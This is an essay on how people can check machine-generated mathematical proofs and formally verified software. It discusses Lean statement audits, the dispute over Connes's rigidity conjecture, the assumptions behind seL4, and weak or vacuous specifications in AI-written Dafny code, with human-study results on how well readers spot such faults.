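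For a proof that needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug and 1/10,000 for the proof, so the reward for honesty is much harder to detect in training for the proof.

If an argument isn't stable, the rules still protect the judge, but only by rejecting correct arguments along with incorrect ones. Barnes and Christiano's original difficulty therefore remains for long, fragile arguments. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the verdict on a particular question may be wrong. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the authors found and corrected the error.

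Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs may depend too precisely on each subclaim. They propose having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and using debate only for less exact ones. Lean would catch any false inference, but people would still have to check the definitions, and a reader who samples 30 of a thousand definitions faces the same odds as the judge.

### Fluent writing and misplaced confidence

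Readers also judge a proof by how well its author writes. Tao told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. The article describes a 2025 meeting where leading mathematicians tested an OpenAI model and were amazed by how much it sounded like one of them.

Good writing could become less useful as a sign that a proof is right. Suppose there are equal numbers of right and wrong proofs, and 80 per cent of the right ones are well written but only 20 per cent of the wrong ones are. A well-written proof is then right 80 per cent of the time. If AI systems write all the proofs well, a well-written proof is right only half the time, and readers who still rely on good writing as a sign of correctness will be too trusting.

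Tao's remark is an expert's opinion, and there is little direct evidence on whether people check proofs less critically when they are easier to read. The closest evidence is a tentative sign in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment that people became more willing to accept solutions, both right and wrong.

A direct test is to give one group of readers sound and flawed proofs in polished prose and another group the same proofs in plain, slightly clumsy prose. If polish helps readers check proofs, they should accept more of the sound proofs and fewer of the flawed ones. If they instead accept more of both, for example 95 per cent of the sound proofs rather than 90 and 54 per cent of the flawed ones rather than 40, then their ability to tell the two apart (d′) is still about 1.5, and the polish has only made them more lenient. They would probably also finish sooner and rate the proofs as easier,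 so a measure validated only on time or ratings would show an improvement.

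## Deciding what people should read in a machine-generated proof

How well a proof is written doesn't affect whether a kernel accepts it. Once the kernel has accepted a proof, people reviewing it for correctness check the formal statement and its definitions instead, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

Machine-checked material contains mistakes often enough to matter. 梦晨 (2026) reports in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”* that an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems produced 4,833 findings, all in material that had passed machine checking. The findings included counterexamples, unsound axioms and empty theorems. An empty theorem, such as a claim about every natural number below zero, is true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions.

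### The statements of OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an internal model had found, with Lean proofs of all ten. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the proofs take up 20.6 MB. The statements of the twelve main theorems, which OpenAI put in separate files, take up 55.6 KB, so there are 379 bytes of proof for every byte of statement.

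Keeping the statement and the proof in separate files lets a reader ignore the long proof files. A program called Comparator takes both files and checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement. Its documentation on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, explains how to add nanoda as a second kernel.

But a short file can still take a long time to check. The twelve files contain 218 local definitions, which the model wrote for these statements instead of taking them from Mathlib. Many people have used Mathlib's definitions and would probably have noticed a serious mistake, but the local ones are new. The statements about spherical codes need 60 local definitions, and those about the closest vector problem need 40, including a version of Turing machines. Two other files need only three each. The statement on Connes's rigidity conjecture has 22 in 223 lines. Kallel and El Louadi estimate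 that a reader who knows both Lean and von Neumann algebras could get through it in an afternoon but would need days to vouch for it.

Their paper is a preprint, though they say anyone can reproduce the figures from the repository's list of files. noze also counts twelve main statements, and both sources report that the repository gives its review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning an AI system did the review. That is evidence of what OpenAI recorded, but it doesn't prove that no person read the statements.

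The figures are also a crude guide to effort. In a count of definitions, a one-line abbreviation counts as much as the definition of a Turing machine. The count also doesn't separate notions that Mathlib already defines from those the author had to define because Mathlib lacks them. The reading load described earlier, which adds up the tokens in a statement and in every definition the reader doesn't know, would be a better measure.

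### Six kinds of mismatch

Kallel and El Louadi list six ways in which a formal statement can differ from the claim it stands for.

| Mismatch | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order of "for every" and "there is" | Does a constant depend on something it shouldn't? | Flyspeck's bound on sphere packings |
| Replacement statement | Does the claim really follow from the easier version? | Flyspeck's use of finite containers instead of a limit |
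| Local definition | Does it agree with the standard one? | 218 definitions in OpenAI's ten results |
| Narrower range | Does the theorem cover every case in the claim? | The spaces used to define property (T) in the Connes statement |
| Condition met by the wrong object | Is this the object the author means? | The disputed groups in the Connes counterexample |
| Encoding of computation | Do the encoded machines and problems match the usual ones? | OpenAI's Turing machines for the closest vector problem |

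Flyspeck was Thomas Hales's project to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal spheres can fill at most π/√18 of space, or about 74 per cent. His theorem says that for every packing there is a constant c such that, inside a ball of any radius r, the density is at most

π/√18 + c/r.

In 2017 N. Scharf pointed out that the formal statement lets c depend on the packing, whereas the intended statement has one c for all packings. For any single packing the two versions give the same limit, because c/r shrinks to zero as r grows, so the usual form of the Kepler conjecture is unaffected. But only the version with one constant gives one bound that holds for every packing in a ball of a given size. If some packing had c = 1,000, the bound at r = 100 would be 0.74 + 10, which is useless because no density exceeds 1. An engineer who relied on the formal theorem to limit how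 many spheres fit in a container could make a mistake, even though the kernel had accepted every step of the proof.

No program can prove that a formal statement matches an informal question. A proof would first require someone to write the question in a formal language, and the same doubt would then apply to that version. Kallel and El Louadi take this argument from the philosopher James Fetzer, who applied it to computer programs in 1988, and conclude that a person must make the final judgement. The argument rules out a proof that the two match, but it doesn't show that only people can judge whether they do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) lists this comparison among the tasks that AI agents can do, as long as someone measures how often they are wrong.

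### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

Mathematicians can use any group to build a von Neumann algebra, a collection of operators on a space that is usually infinite-dimensional. Different groups can produce the same algebra. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens to groups that meet two conditions. One condition, known as ICC, is that every element x except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, the elements of the form gxg⁻¹. The other, Kazhdan's property (T), is roughly that whenever the group acts on a space of vectors and barely moves some vector, it leaves a non-zero vector fixed.

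OpenAI's Lean theorem states that there is an infinite family of such groups, no two isomorphic, which all have the same algebra. Within a day J. L. Nielsen published a critique. According to 梦晨, he traced the objects in the written account through 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that one of the groups meets neither condition. He argued that the lemmas about ICC are about a transformed version of the group and don't cover the elements of its centre. A central element commutes with everything, so its only conjugate is itself, and a group with any central element besides the identity is not ICC.

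This objection can succeed against the Lean theorem only if a definition is wrong. The theorem is that groups with certain properties exist, and Kallel and El Louadi report that ICC is one of those properties and is defined in the standard way. If the lemmas had missed some elements of the group, the kernel would have rejected the proof. The groups in the Lean file could differ from those in OpenAI's manuscript, but then the manuscript would need correcting and the theorem would stand. Kallel and El Louadi think that a reader can't settle this kind of dispute from the statement alone, which seems too pessimistic for an existence theorem. Their warning is fair for theorems about a particular construction, because the reader then has to check that the construction in the file is the right one.

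People still have to read the definitions, and property (T) is the obvious one to start with. Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes, to avoid paradoxes like that of the set of all sets. OpenAI's definition considers only spaces at the same level as the group. Kallel and El Louadi list this as a point for an expert to check, not as a defect. The restriction is probably harmless, because when a countable group lacks property (T), a space with a countable basis is enough to show it, and Lean has copies of all such spaces at its lowest level. A specialist would have to check the definitions of the algebra, its trace and isomorphism in the same way.

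By 28 August a mathematician at OpenAI had rebutted the critique, and other people had pointed out an apparent error in its group theory. Some had also asked whether a machine had written it and whether its author's institution existed beyond a website. The critique was still circulating on 13 September, when theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, quoted its claim that "the conjecture remains open".

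Other work makes that claim doubtful. In *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (2026), S. Zhou constructs a different pair of groups that contradicts the conjecture. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, count this as independent confirmation that the conjecture is false, although Zhou had help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They add that nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger result about an infinite family. The online encyclopedia MathWorld already presents that result as established, but its entry isn't a review.

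The conjecture therefore looks false, and the critique looks wrong on its main point. The most useful addition would be a specialist's published report on the 22 definitions, but Kallel and El Louadi had found none by 28 August. Sienicki and Sienicki collected only one review of this result. It is favourable, but the reviewer judged mainly the construction.

### The unit distance counterexample

OpenAI's previous major result had a much easier reception. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that a suitably scaled square grid is close to the best arrangement. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found better arrangements. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* quotes Will Sawin of Princeton, who estimates that the improvement grows by about 1 per cent each time the number of points doubles. A million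 points is about twenty doublings, so at that rate there would be some 22 per cent more pairs.

On the day of the announcement, outside mathematicians (nine according to The Decoder, though Kallel and El Louadi name five) published a shorter version of the proof that they had verified themselves. They connected its main ideas with earlier work in number theory, and other researchers accepted the result within weeks. Readers of that version could check the whole argument, including whether it answered Erdős's question.

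Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with the Connes dispute to show that certificates can't replace qualified readers. The two cases differ in other ways too. Anyone can understand a question about points and distances, so nobody had to worry about its definitions, and far more mathematicians know the problem. The mathematicians must also have had the proof before the announcement, since their paper came out at the same time. Comparing two cases can't show which difference mattered most, but it suggests that recruiting readers before announcing a result is an easy precaution.

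### When the Lean proof is a different proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI published a 166-page written proof and the Lean files. Checking the files in Lean does not by itself show that the written argument is correct.

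Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that a machine can certify a claim even when the written proof it was given is wrong. Their first example is the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a false proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression is 1, but this product is −1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof, which the kernel certified.

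A system's Lean proof can depart from the written proof because the system usually revises it until the kernel accepts it, and nothing rewards the system for keeping to the original. If a written step is false, the system can succeed only by departing from that step.

In the Navier-Stokes files, Bastounis and colleagues found a lemma that bounds the first m derivatives of a solution. The written version assumes control of m + 4 derivatives of a given function, and the closest Lean version assumes m + 5, so the Lean lemma is weaker. The written bound nevertheless looks right. If the function is a sum of waves with frequencies k, control of m + 4 derivatives makes the waves shrink like |k|^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives multiplies them by up to |k|^m, and solving the equation costs roughly another factor of |k|. The terms therefore shrink like

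|k|^(m + 1 − (m + 4)) = |k|^−3,

and in two dimensions any power beyond 2 gives a finite sum.

Bastounis and colleagues' other example is harder to dismiss. The written bound on the effect of pressure depends on one quantity, while the Lean bound also depends on a second and comes from a different argument. Neither bound simply implies the other, so anyone who wants to use the written one has to check it without relying on the Lean files. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that any part of the written proof is false.

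They also prove that removing every ambiguity from mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case over all possible texts, so it is weak evidence of how often a careful reader would fail on a particular paper. In practice, when they asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma with the extra derivative, it located the discrepancy in under four minutes. A model can therefore suggest where to look, but the team still spent a lot of time confirming each mismatch by hand.

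### What to read in each case

A formal proof whose statement uses only Mathlib's definitions needs the least reading. The reader checks the proof with a second kernel, prints the axioms it uses and reads the statement. The reader then derives a few known consequences from the statement, as people did for the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Nobody needs to read the argument to decide whether the theorem is true.

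If the statement has its own definitions, the work is mostly in those, and much of it can happen before a specialist gets involved:

1. List the local definitions that the statement depends on, and ignore those that only the proof uses.
2. Where Mathlib defines the same notion, ask the author for a Lean proof that the two definitions agree. The reader can then rely on Mathlib's version.
3. Test the others on known examples. A definition of ICC should hold for the free group on two generators and fail for the integers, where every element has only itself as a conjugate. A definition of property (T) should hold for the 3-by-3 integer matrices with determinant 1 and fail for the integers.
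4. Give the remaining definitions to a specialist, starting with those that most of the others depend on.

Test examples can't prove that a definition is right, but they quickly expose one that is always true or always false.

When a written proof comes with a Lean proof that may not match it, readers first have to decide what to rely on. Someone who needs only the theorem can review the formal statement and skip the written argument. Someone who wants to use a lemma from the paper should find it in the Lean files, compare the assumptions and conclusions, and check the written proof if they differ. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 reviews of the ten results, and no error reported in a main result has been confirmed and held up under scrutiny. But one reviewer of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, for example, asked for major revision because the analysis was too compressed to check.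 This problem matters much more to people who want to reuse the analysis than to those who only cite the theorem.

A proof with no formal version needs the most reading. The reader checks what it assumes and how its main parts fit together, then goes through the steps, starting with those that several automated provers fail to prove. If one lemma causes most of the doubt, formalising it may be quicker than arguing about it.

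Readers should also work from the original document. An early review of OpenAI's proof about quantum games reported that a condition was the wrong way round, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol. With the bar, the symbol meant the probability of failure; without it, the probability of success. The reviewers withdrew the objection once they saw the typeset page. Sienicki and Sienicki, who report this, worked on that review and aren't independent of the other reviews either.

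A large release can contain all of these cases. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. It warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Reviewing them at four hours each would take one person 2,888 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work. Sorting them by case first would show which need only a short look at the statement.

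Lean code isn't enough for this sorting, because somebody also has to run it. On 4 December OpenAI posted six manuscripts that claim to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture*, reports that nobody had run the accompanying formal proof. Until somebody does, readers should treat the result as having only an informal proof.

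### Choosing between results

When there is more to read than anyone has time for, reviewers can estimate what an hour spent on each result is worth:

value per hour = chance of error × chance that review finds it × consequence / hours.

The consequence can be scored on any scale, as long as the scale is the same for every result. A lemma that nobody uses might score 1, and a theorem that supports a hundred other papers might score 10. The numbers below are invented.

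| Result | Chance of error | Chance that review finds it | Consequence | Hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |

Reviewers should start with C because checking it takes only an hour, even though an error there matters least. They should check B last, even though it is as likely to be wrong as C and an error there matters ten times as much.

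The formula uses the measure of difficulty twice, because a harder proof takes longer to check and its errors are easier to miss. Suppose A is harder than the measure predicted, so that review takes eight hours instead of four and finds an error 40 per cent of the time instead of 80. Its value falls to 0.05 × 0.4 × 10 / 8 = 0.025, a quarter of the estimate, and A drops from second place to last. If B takes only five hours, its value rises to 0.20, which puts it first. If C takes more than 1.6 hours, it loses first place to A.

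An error that affects all results equally does less harm. If every review takes twice as long as predicted, every value halves and the order stays the same. A measure therefore needs only accurate relative review times to set the order, but predicting how many results a team can finish requires actual hours.

Following the ranking can also be a mistake when an unfinished review is worth little. With 20 hours available, reviewers who follow it finish C and A in five hours and don't have time to finish B. Their expected benefit is 0.16 + 0.40 = 0.56, whereas spending all 20 hours on B would give 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.0. For large reviews, it is better to compare whole plans than to go down a list.

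The chance of error is the hardest number to obtain. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate and repeat the audit whenever the models change. If experts find 3 flawed results in a sample of 60 and usually catch 80 per cent of flaws, the estimated error rate is 3 / (0.8 × 60), or about 6 per cent. An estimate based on so few errors is rough. Each of the four cases should have its own estimate, which for a formal proof should cover only errors in the statement.

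### Tools that make proofs easier to read

Reviewers get more out of each hour when a tool shortens review without hiding errors. In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) built an interface that links a written proof to a Lean version. A reader chooses a number with a slider and sees every step worked out for it. If the number violates an assumption, the interface marks the step that fails. For example, the theorem that x² − 1 is not prime assumes x > 2, because x = 2 gives 3, which is prime. Clicking on a claim shows which earlier steps it depends on and which later ones use it.

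They tested it on 16 computer science students, who studied one pair of theorems with the interface and another as ordinary text with a chatbot. The students then answered questions from memory. On a scale from 0 to 3, their answers averaged 2.59 for correctness after using the interface and 1.67 after the chatbot. They were no better with the interface at putting shuffled steps back in order, and their ratings of mental demand did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

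This is a large gain in comprehension for such a small study, but it isn't evidence about checking, because the proofs contained no seeded errors. Some questions also suited the interface, such as those about using examples to see why an assumption is necessary. The proofs were short and algebraic, with whole numbers as inputs, and many research proofs have no number for a slider to change. The display of dependencies should carry over better to research proofs, and it could help with the forgotten premises that pebble counts are meant to measure.

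The interface also depends on the Lean proof following the written one. In a trial with the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, the written proof factored the expression as (n + 1)(n − 1), while the Lean proof substituted n = 2k + 1. The links between the two then failed. In longer proofs, a reader might explore a different argument from the written one.

People can instead write a paper from the Lean proof. Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) did this in *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular*, for a theorem about which primes divide certain Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions important in number theory. Axiom Math's AI system had produced the Lean statement and proof, and the team then wrote an exposition that readers can follow without the code. The Lean proof covers only the main theorem, so readers have to check the paper's several corollaries themselves. Papers like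 this should mark which claims a kernel has accepted.

Rewriting a proof is worth the time when enough people will read the result. If writing an exposition takes 30 hours and cuts each person's reading time from 20 hours to 8, it saves time overall once three people have read it. The exposition can also introduce new mistakes.

### Reading proofs that a kernel has already accepted

Reading a certified proof can reveal a mistake in the statement, so Gusev and Bernal Neira are right to call it "learning, not review" only as far as the individual steps are concerned. Kallel and El Louadi point out that people who checked a proof line by line also used to check the statement, because they had to understand its objects to follow the argument. A reader may notice, for instance, that the proof of a supposedly deep theorem takes three lines or never uses the theorem's main assumption. Either can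 be a sign of a wrong definition, which someone who reads only the statement may miss.

The stronger reason to read a proof is that readers can then try its ideas on other problems. In the unit distance proof, an obvious approach was to keep one extended number system and take larger and larger pieces of it, which gives Erdős's bound again. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to richer number systems. A mathematician who knows only that the conjecture is false can't try this idea on another problem.

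Readers have already reused one of the ten results in this way. OpenAI's model had constructed a non-sofic group, one that finite permutations can't approximate. Within weeks of the announcement, F. Fournier-Facio used the same criterion to find a different source of examples, and G. Kun and A. Thom studied the mechanism and derived further non-sofic groups from it, as Sienicki and Sienicki describe. The triage formula would assign no value to their reading, because it counts only the errors that readers find.

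## Deciding what people should read in verified software

As with a theorem, a machine can check the proof that a program meets its specification, but a person still has to read the specification. Software also requires checking the assumptions made about the physical machine and the unverified code that usually runs alongside the program. The proof holds only if both behave as assumed.

### What the seL4 proofs leave to people

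seL4 is a kernel in the operating-system sense, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. It is the core program that controls which other programs may use which memory and devices. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, describe test flights of a Boeing helicopter that ran on it. Its developers used Isabelle to prove that the C code does only what an abstract specification permits. On some processors the proof extends to the binary code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

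In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), Gernot Heiser of the seL4 project gives seL4's size as 8,500 lines of code, 4,900 of specification and 165,000 of hand-written proof. He says the usual figure of 200,000 includes generated proofs, although Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* describes all 200,000 as hand-written. By 2017 the proofs had grown to more than 600,000 lines, as the team proved more properties.

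Someone who reads the specification instead of the original proofs therefore reads about a thirty-fourth as much, but the specification is still more than half as long as the code. Klein and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between the two lengths across seL4's system calls, so larger programs will probably have larger specifications. They recommend proving shorter properties about the specification, such as integrity, which means that no program can change data without permission to write to it. Someone who cares only about integrity can read that statement and its definitions. However, a kernel that refused every request would also have integrity, so anyone writing programs for seL4 still needs the full specification.

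seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted.

| Assumption | What it covers | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM processors | Review it by hand |
| Boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines | Review it by hand |
| Code manages caches and address tables correctly | Hardware features missing from the model | Review it by hand |
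| Conditions on virtual memory are complete | A list that the developers drew up themselves | Look for a missing condition |
| No device overwrites the kernel's memory | Devices that access memory without going through the processor | Check every such device and its driver |
| Hardware works as modelled | The chip and its operating conditions | Choose and test the hardware |
| The model includes every channel for leaks | Only the proof that secrets stay secret | Treat leaks through timing as possible |

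The developers acknowledge that the last assumption is false. The assembly and boot code total about 1,540 lines, which a few people could review thoroughly. The row about devices is different because it concerns the product that contains seL4. A network card that copies incoming data straight into memory might overwrite the kernel. The proofs don't show whether a particular machine has such a card, so every company that builds on seL4 has to check this again.

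Users also need to confirm that they are running the verified version. The developers warn on the seL4 website that some properties hold only on certain processors and configurations. *Which code is verified?*, a developer's answer on the project's forum, explains that every C function in a verified build has a proof, has an explicit assumption about it, or never runs. The functions with assumptions are mostly easy to find because the source labels boot code.

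Assumptions about the physical world need testing as well as reading. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, a team of attackers received full control of a Linux system running on top of seL4 in a test vehicle. They could not break out of it, although they had succeeded against the original software in the programme's vehicles. The result is evidence about both the assumptions and the proof, but only for the attacks the team tried.

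### A sorting function that returns an empty list

A specification can be much easier to read than seL4's and still be wrong. Suppose a function takes a list A of n numbers and returns a list R, and the specification requires only that R be in increasing order:

R[i − 1] ≤ R[i] for every i from 1 to the length of R minus 1.

A function that always returns the empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two neighbours in the wrong order. A proof assistant would accept the proof immediately. Each of the obvious repairs, most of which Heiser discusses, leaves another gap.

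| What the specification requires of R | A wrong result it permits for [1, 0, 1] |
|---|---|
| Increasing order | [ ] |
| Increasing order and the same length as A | [0, 1, 2] |
| Increasing order, the same length as A, and only numbers that occur in A | [0, 0, 1] |
| Increasing order, and every number occurs as often in R as in A | None |

The missing condition concerns how often each number occurs, and it makes the conditions on length and membership unnecessary. Heiser sketches the earlier conditions in symbols but does not attempt this one, because he is sure he would get it wrong.

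The first specification is the shortest and would do best on nearly any measure of the text, whether of length, symbols or nesting. But it is harder to check than the last. A sorting function should meet every condition in it, so a reader going line by line will agree with each one. To find the fault, she has to think of an unwanted result that the specification allows. The last specification takes longer to read because she has to understand the condition on counts, but it has no missing condition to find. Adding conditions doesn't always help either. The third specification has three conditions and is still wrong, although the fourth needs only two to be right.

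Real systems have had the same kind of gap. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found in IronFleet, a verified distributed system. The code carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When Fonseca's team switched off the part that removes duplicate requests, the proof still went through. In a bank, a duplicated request could mean paying the same bill twice.

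### Statement size and proof size

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, looked for a way to predict the length of a proof from its statement alone. They measured 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large Isabelle projects. They found that proof length grows with the square of the number of different definitions in the statement. A statement with 200 definitions will typically need a proof about four times as long as one with 100.

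Klein and colleagues note that the multiplier varies widely between projects. In most projects, the relation between statement size and proof length is also much weaker unless the count leaves out definitions that appear in the statement but never in its proof. Nobody knows exactly which definitions those are until the proof exists. With them left out, statement size accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in proof length in one part of seL4. A later study of about 200 Isabelle projects found a good fit in only about 50, many of which were software verification projects.

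In seL4, the work of writing proofs grew in proportion to their length, so a project manager could use the size of a statement to estimate the work of proving it. Doubling the number of definitions in a statement may quadruple that work without making the statement four times as hard to read. Heiser suggests that proofs grow so fast because each part of a system can affect many others. Among 100 definitions there are 4,950 pairs that might interact, and among 200 there are 19,900. The person writing the proof has to deal with those interactions, but someone who relies on the finished proof may only need to read each definition once, which would take about twice as long for 200 as for 100. She may also need to compare some definitions, but nobody in these studies measured reading.

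Heiser's argument about dividing a system into modules shows how proof effort can fall without reducing how much people must read. If proof effort grows with the square of specification size, dividing a specification into four equal modules cuts the effort for each proof to a sixteenth, and the total to a quarter. People still have to read all four parts, and probably more text overall, because the modules need specifications for how they fit together.

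Proof length and reading effort differ even more when a specification leaves out a condition. Proving that the empty list is in order is trivial, while proving the full sorting specification is much harder. A measure that predicts proof length would rate the faulty specification as easier. The adjusted count is also wrong for readers, because they still have to read a definition that the proof never uses, and should ask why it is there. The unadjusted count is closer to the reading load described earlier, and researchers could test it on people in the same way.

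### How well people find faults in specifications

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested 62 people on specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, which states what must hold at which times, such as "between moves 0 and 20, always stay at least two squares from a red player". Each participant saw 30 cases and had to decide whether every plan that meets the specification wins the game for blue, some plan meets it but loses, or no plan can meet it.

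On average, participants got 45 per cent right. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. People were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone reading the faulty sorting specification would make the same mistake if they imagined a properly sorted list, saw that it fit and looked no further.

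Some participants' cases used formulas, and others used indented English or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English but were no more accurate with it. Neither the number of symbols (17 to 49) nor the depth of nesting (2 to 4) significantly predicted accuracy, although errors were slightly more common at the higher values. These ranges are too narrow to show that size is harmless in a specification of 4,900 lines. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 most familiar with them were just as confident when wrong as when right.

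This was a new task for everyone, and few participants were experts. In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had people learn actively, with and without feedback. Average accuracy was 65 per cent, and they found no significant difference between these methods and no active learning.

Older studies of trained readers raise similar concerns. Siu and colleagues describe one in which students on a specification course read Z, a notation for describing software. The students correctly answered 89 per cent of questions about symbols, 79 per cent about logical implications and 63 per cent about incomplete operations. The lower score for incomplete operations fits the idea that missing conditions are hard to notice, though the questions will also have differed in other ways. In another study of Z, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the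 type of training did.

### Weak specifications in AI-written code

AI systems now write specifications as well as code, so a program can pass verification against a specification that no person has considered. Much of the research uses Dafny, a language in which programmers write the specification next to the code and an automatic prover compares the two. The precondition describes which inputs the code must handle, and the postcondition describes what it must return. Silva and colleagues classify specifications by the outputs they permit:

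- strong: exactly one output for every input that meets the precondition
- weak: more than one output for at least one such input
- vacuous: no input meets the precondition at all

A sorting specification that requires only increasing order is weak. If a specification is vacuous, the prover will accept any code for it, so the proof shows nothing about what the code does.

Their tool shows that a specification is weak by changing the code, checking that the new version still passes verification, and finding an input on which the two versions give different results. In one example, the code calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative. The tool replaced the whole program with one that always returns 0, and the new version passed. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of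 1, the original returns 462, and a reader can see that 0 is wrong without knowing Dafny. The tool shows that a specification is strong by calling the code twice on the same input and using Dafny to prove, from the specification alone, that the results are equal.

Silva and colleagues classified 3,910 specifications from two collections, and 3,323 were weak. The makers of the larger collection had asked a language model for one strong and one weak specification per problem, so this isn't the rate in ordinary AI-written code. In that collection's files with a single piece of code, 70 per cent of the specifications labelled strong were weak, which is a more useful figure.

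People had labelled the smaller collection of 218 specifications, and comparing their labels with the tool's gives a rough idea of how well they checked. They accepted 166 of the 167 strong specifications, but also 19 of the 51 weak ones, or 37 per cent. This looks like the same tendency to approve as in the capture-the-flag experiment. But some of those 19 labels may be right, because the annotators were judging whether the specification matched the task, and a task such as "find a factor of n" can have several correct answers.

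Changing code to test its specification is called mutation. Amaral (2025), in *MutDafny*, applied 40 kinds of change to 794 real Dafny programs and examined some of the changed versions that still passed verification. These revealed five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. Some changes pass only because they don't affect what the program does, so a person or a tool has to separate them from the changes that reveal weak specifications.

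Other work gives examples of gaps in AI-written specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), one problem asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. The model's specification required only that the numbers not both be even, which permits 3 and 6. A model in *VERINA* (2025) wrote the precondition "True", dropping every constraint on the input. Benchmarks made by people have gaps too. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a specification for convolution, a way of combining two lists of numbers, that constrains only the length of the result.

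A quick scan for trivial specifications would miss most weak ones. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures by a model writing Dafny and found that 60 had weak specifications, four had trivial ones, and 51 did not verify. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes a check that takes less than ten milliseconds and tests whether the postcondition refers to a separately named specification. This check can reject a meaningful condition written directly in the postcondition and accept an empty one that has a name.

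Tests with known answers are better at catching weak specifications. Dafny reasons about a call using only the called code's specification. If a programmer asserts that sorting [1, 0, 1] gives [0, 1, 1], Dafny can prove this from the full sorting specification but not from one that requires only increasing order. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), weak postconditions consistently made such tests fail, even where the code had passed verification.

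None of these checks can show whether the one permitted output is the right one. For example, a specification that requires the numbers in decreasing order is strong, but it is wrong for anyone who wanted them in increasing order.

### Judging examples instead of formulas

People may judge a specification better if they see what it permits. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called pick for this purpose. It starts with several candidate versions of what the user asked for, finds examples that some candidates accept and others reject, and shows them to the user to judge. It removes a candidate that conflicts with two of the user's answers. For sorting, the user might reject the output [0, 0, 1] for the input [1, 0, 1], and that answer would count against every specification that permits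 it.

The team tested pick on text patterns and on rules about who may access a document or device. For each kind of task, 50 people chose from a list of candidates, 50 judged examples with the list in view, and 50 judged them without it. The table shows how many got each task right.

| Task | Read the candidates | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
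| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (every candidate wrong) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounts | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to network equipment | 46% | 60% | 64% |

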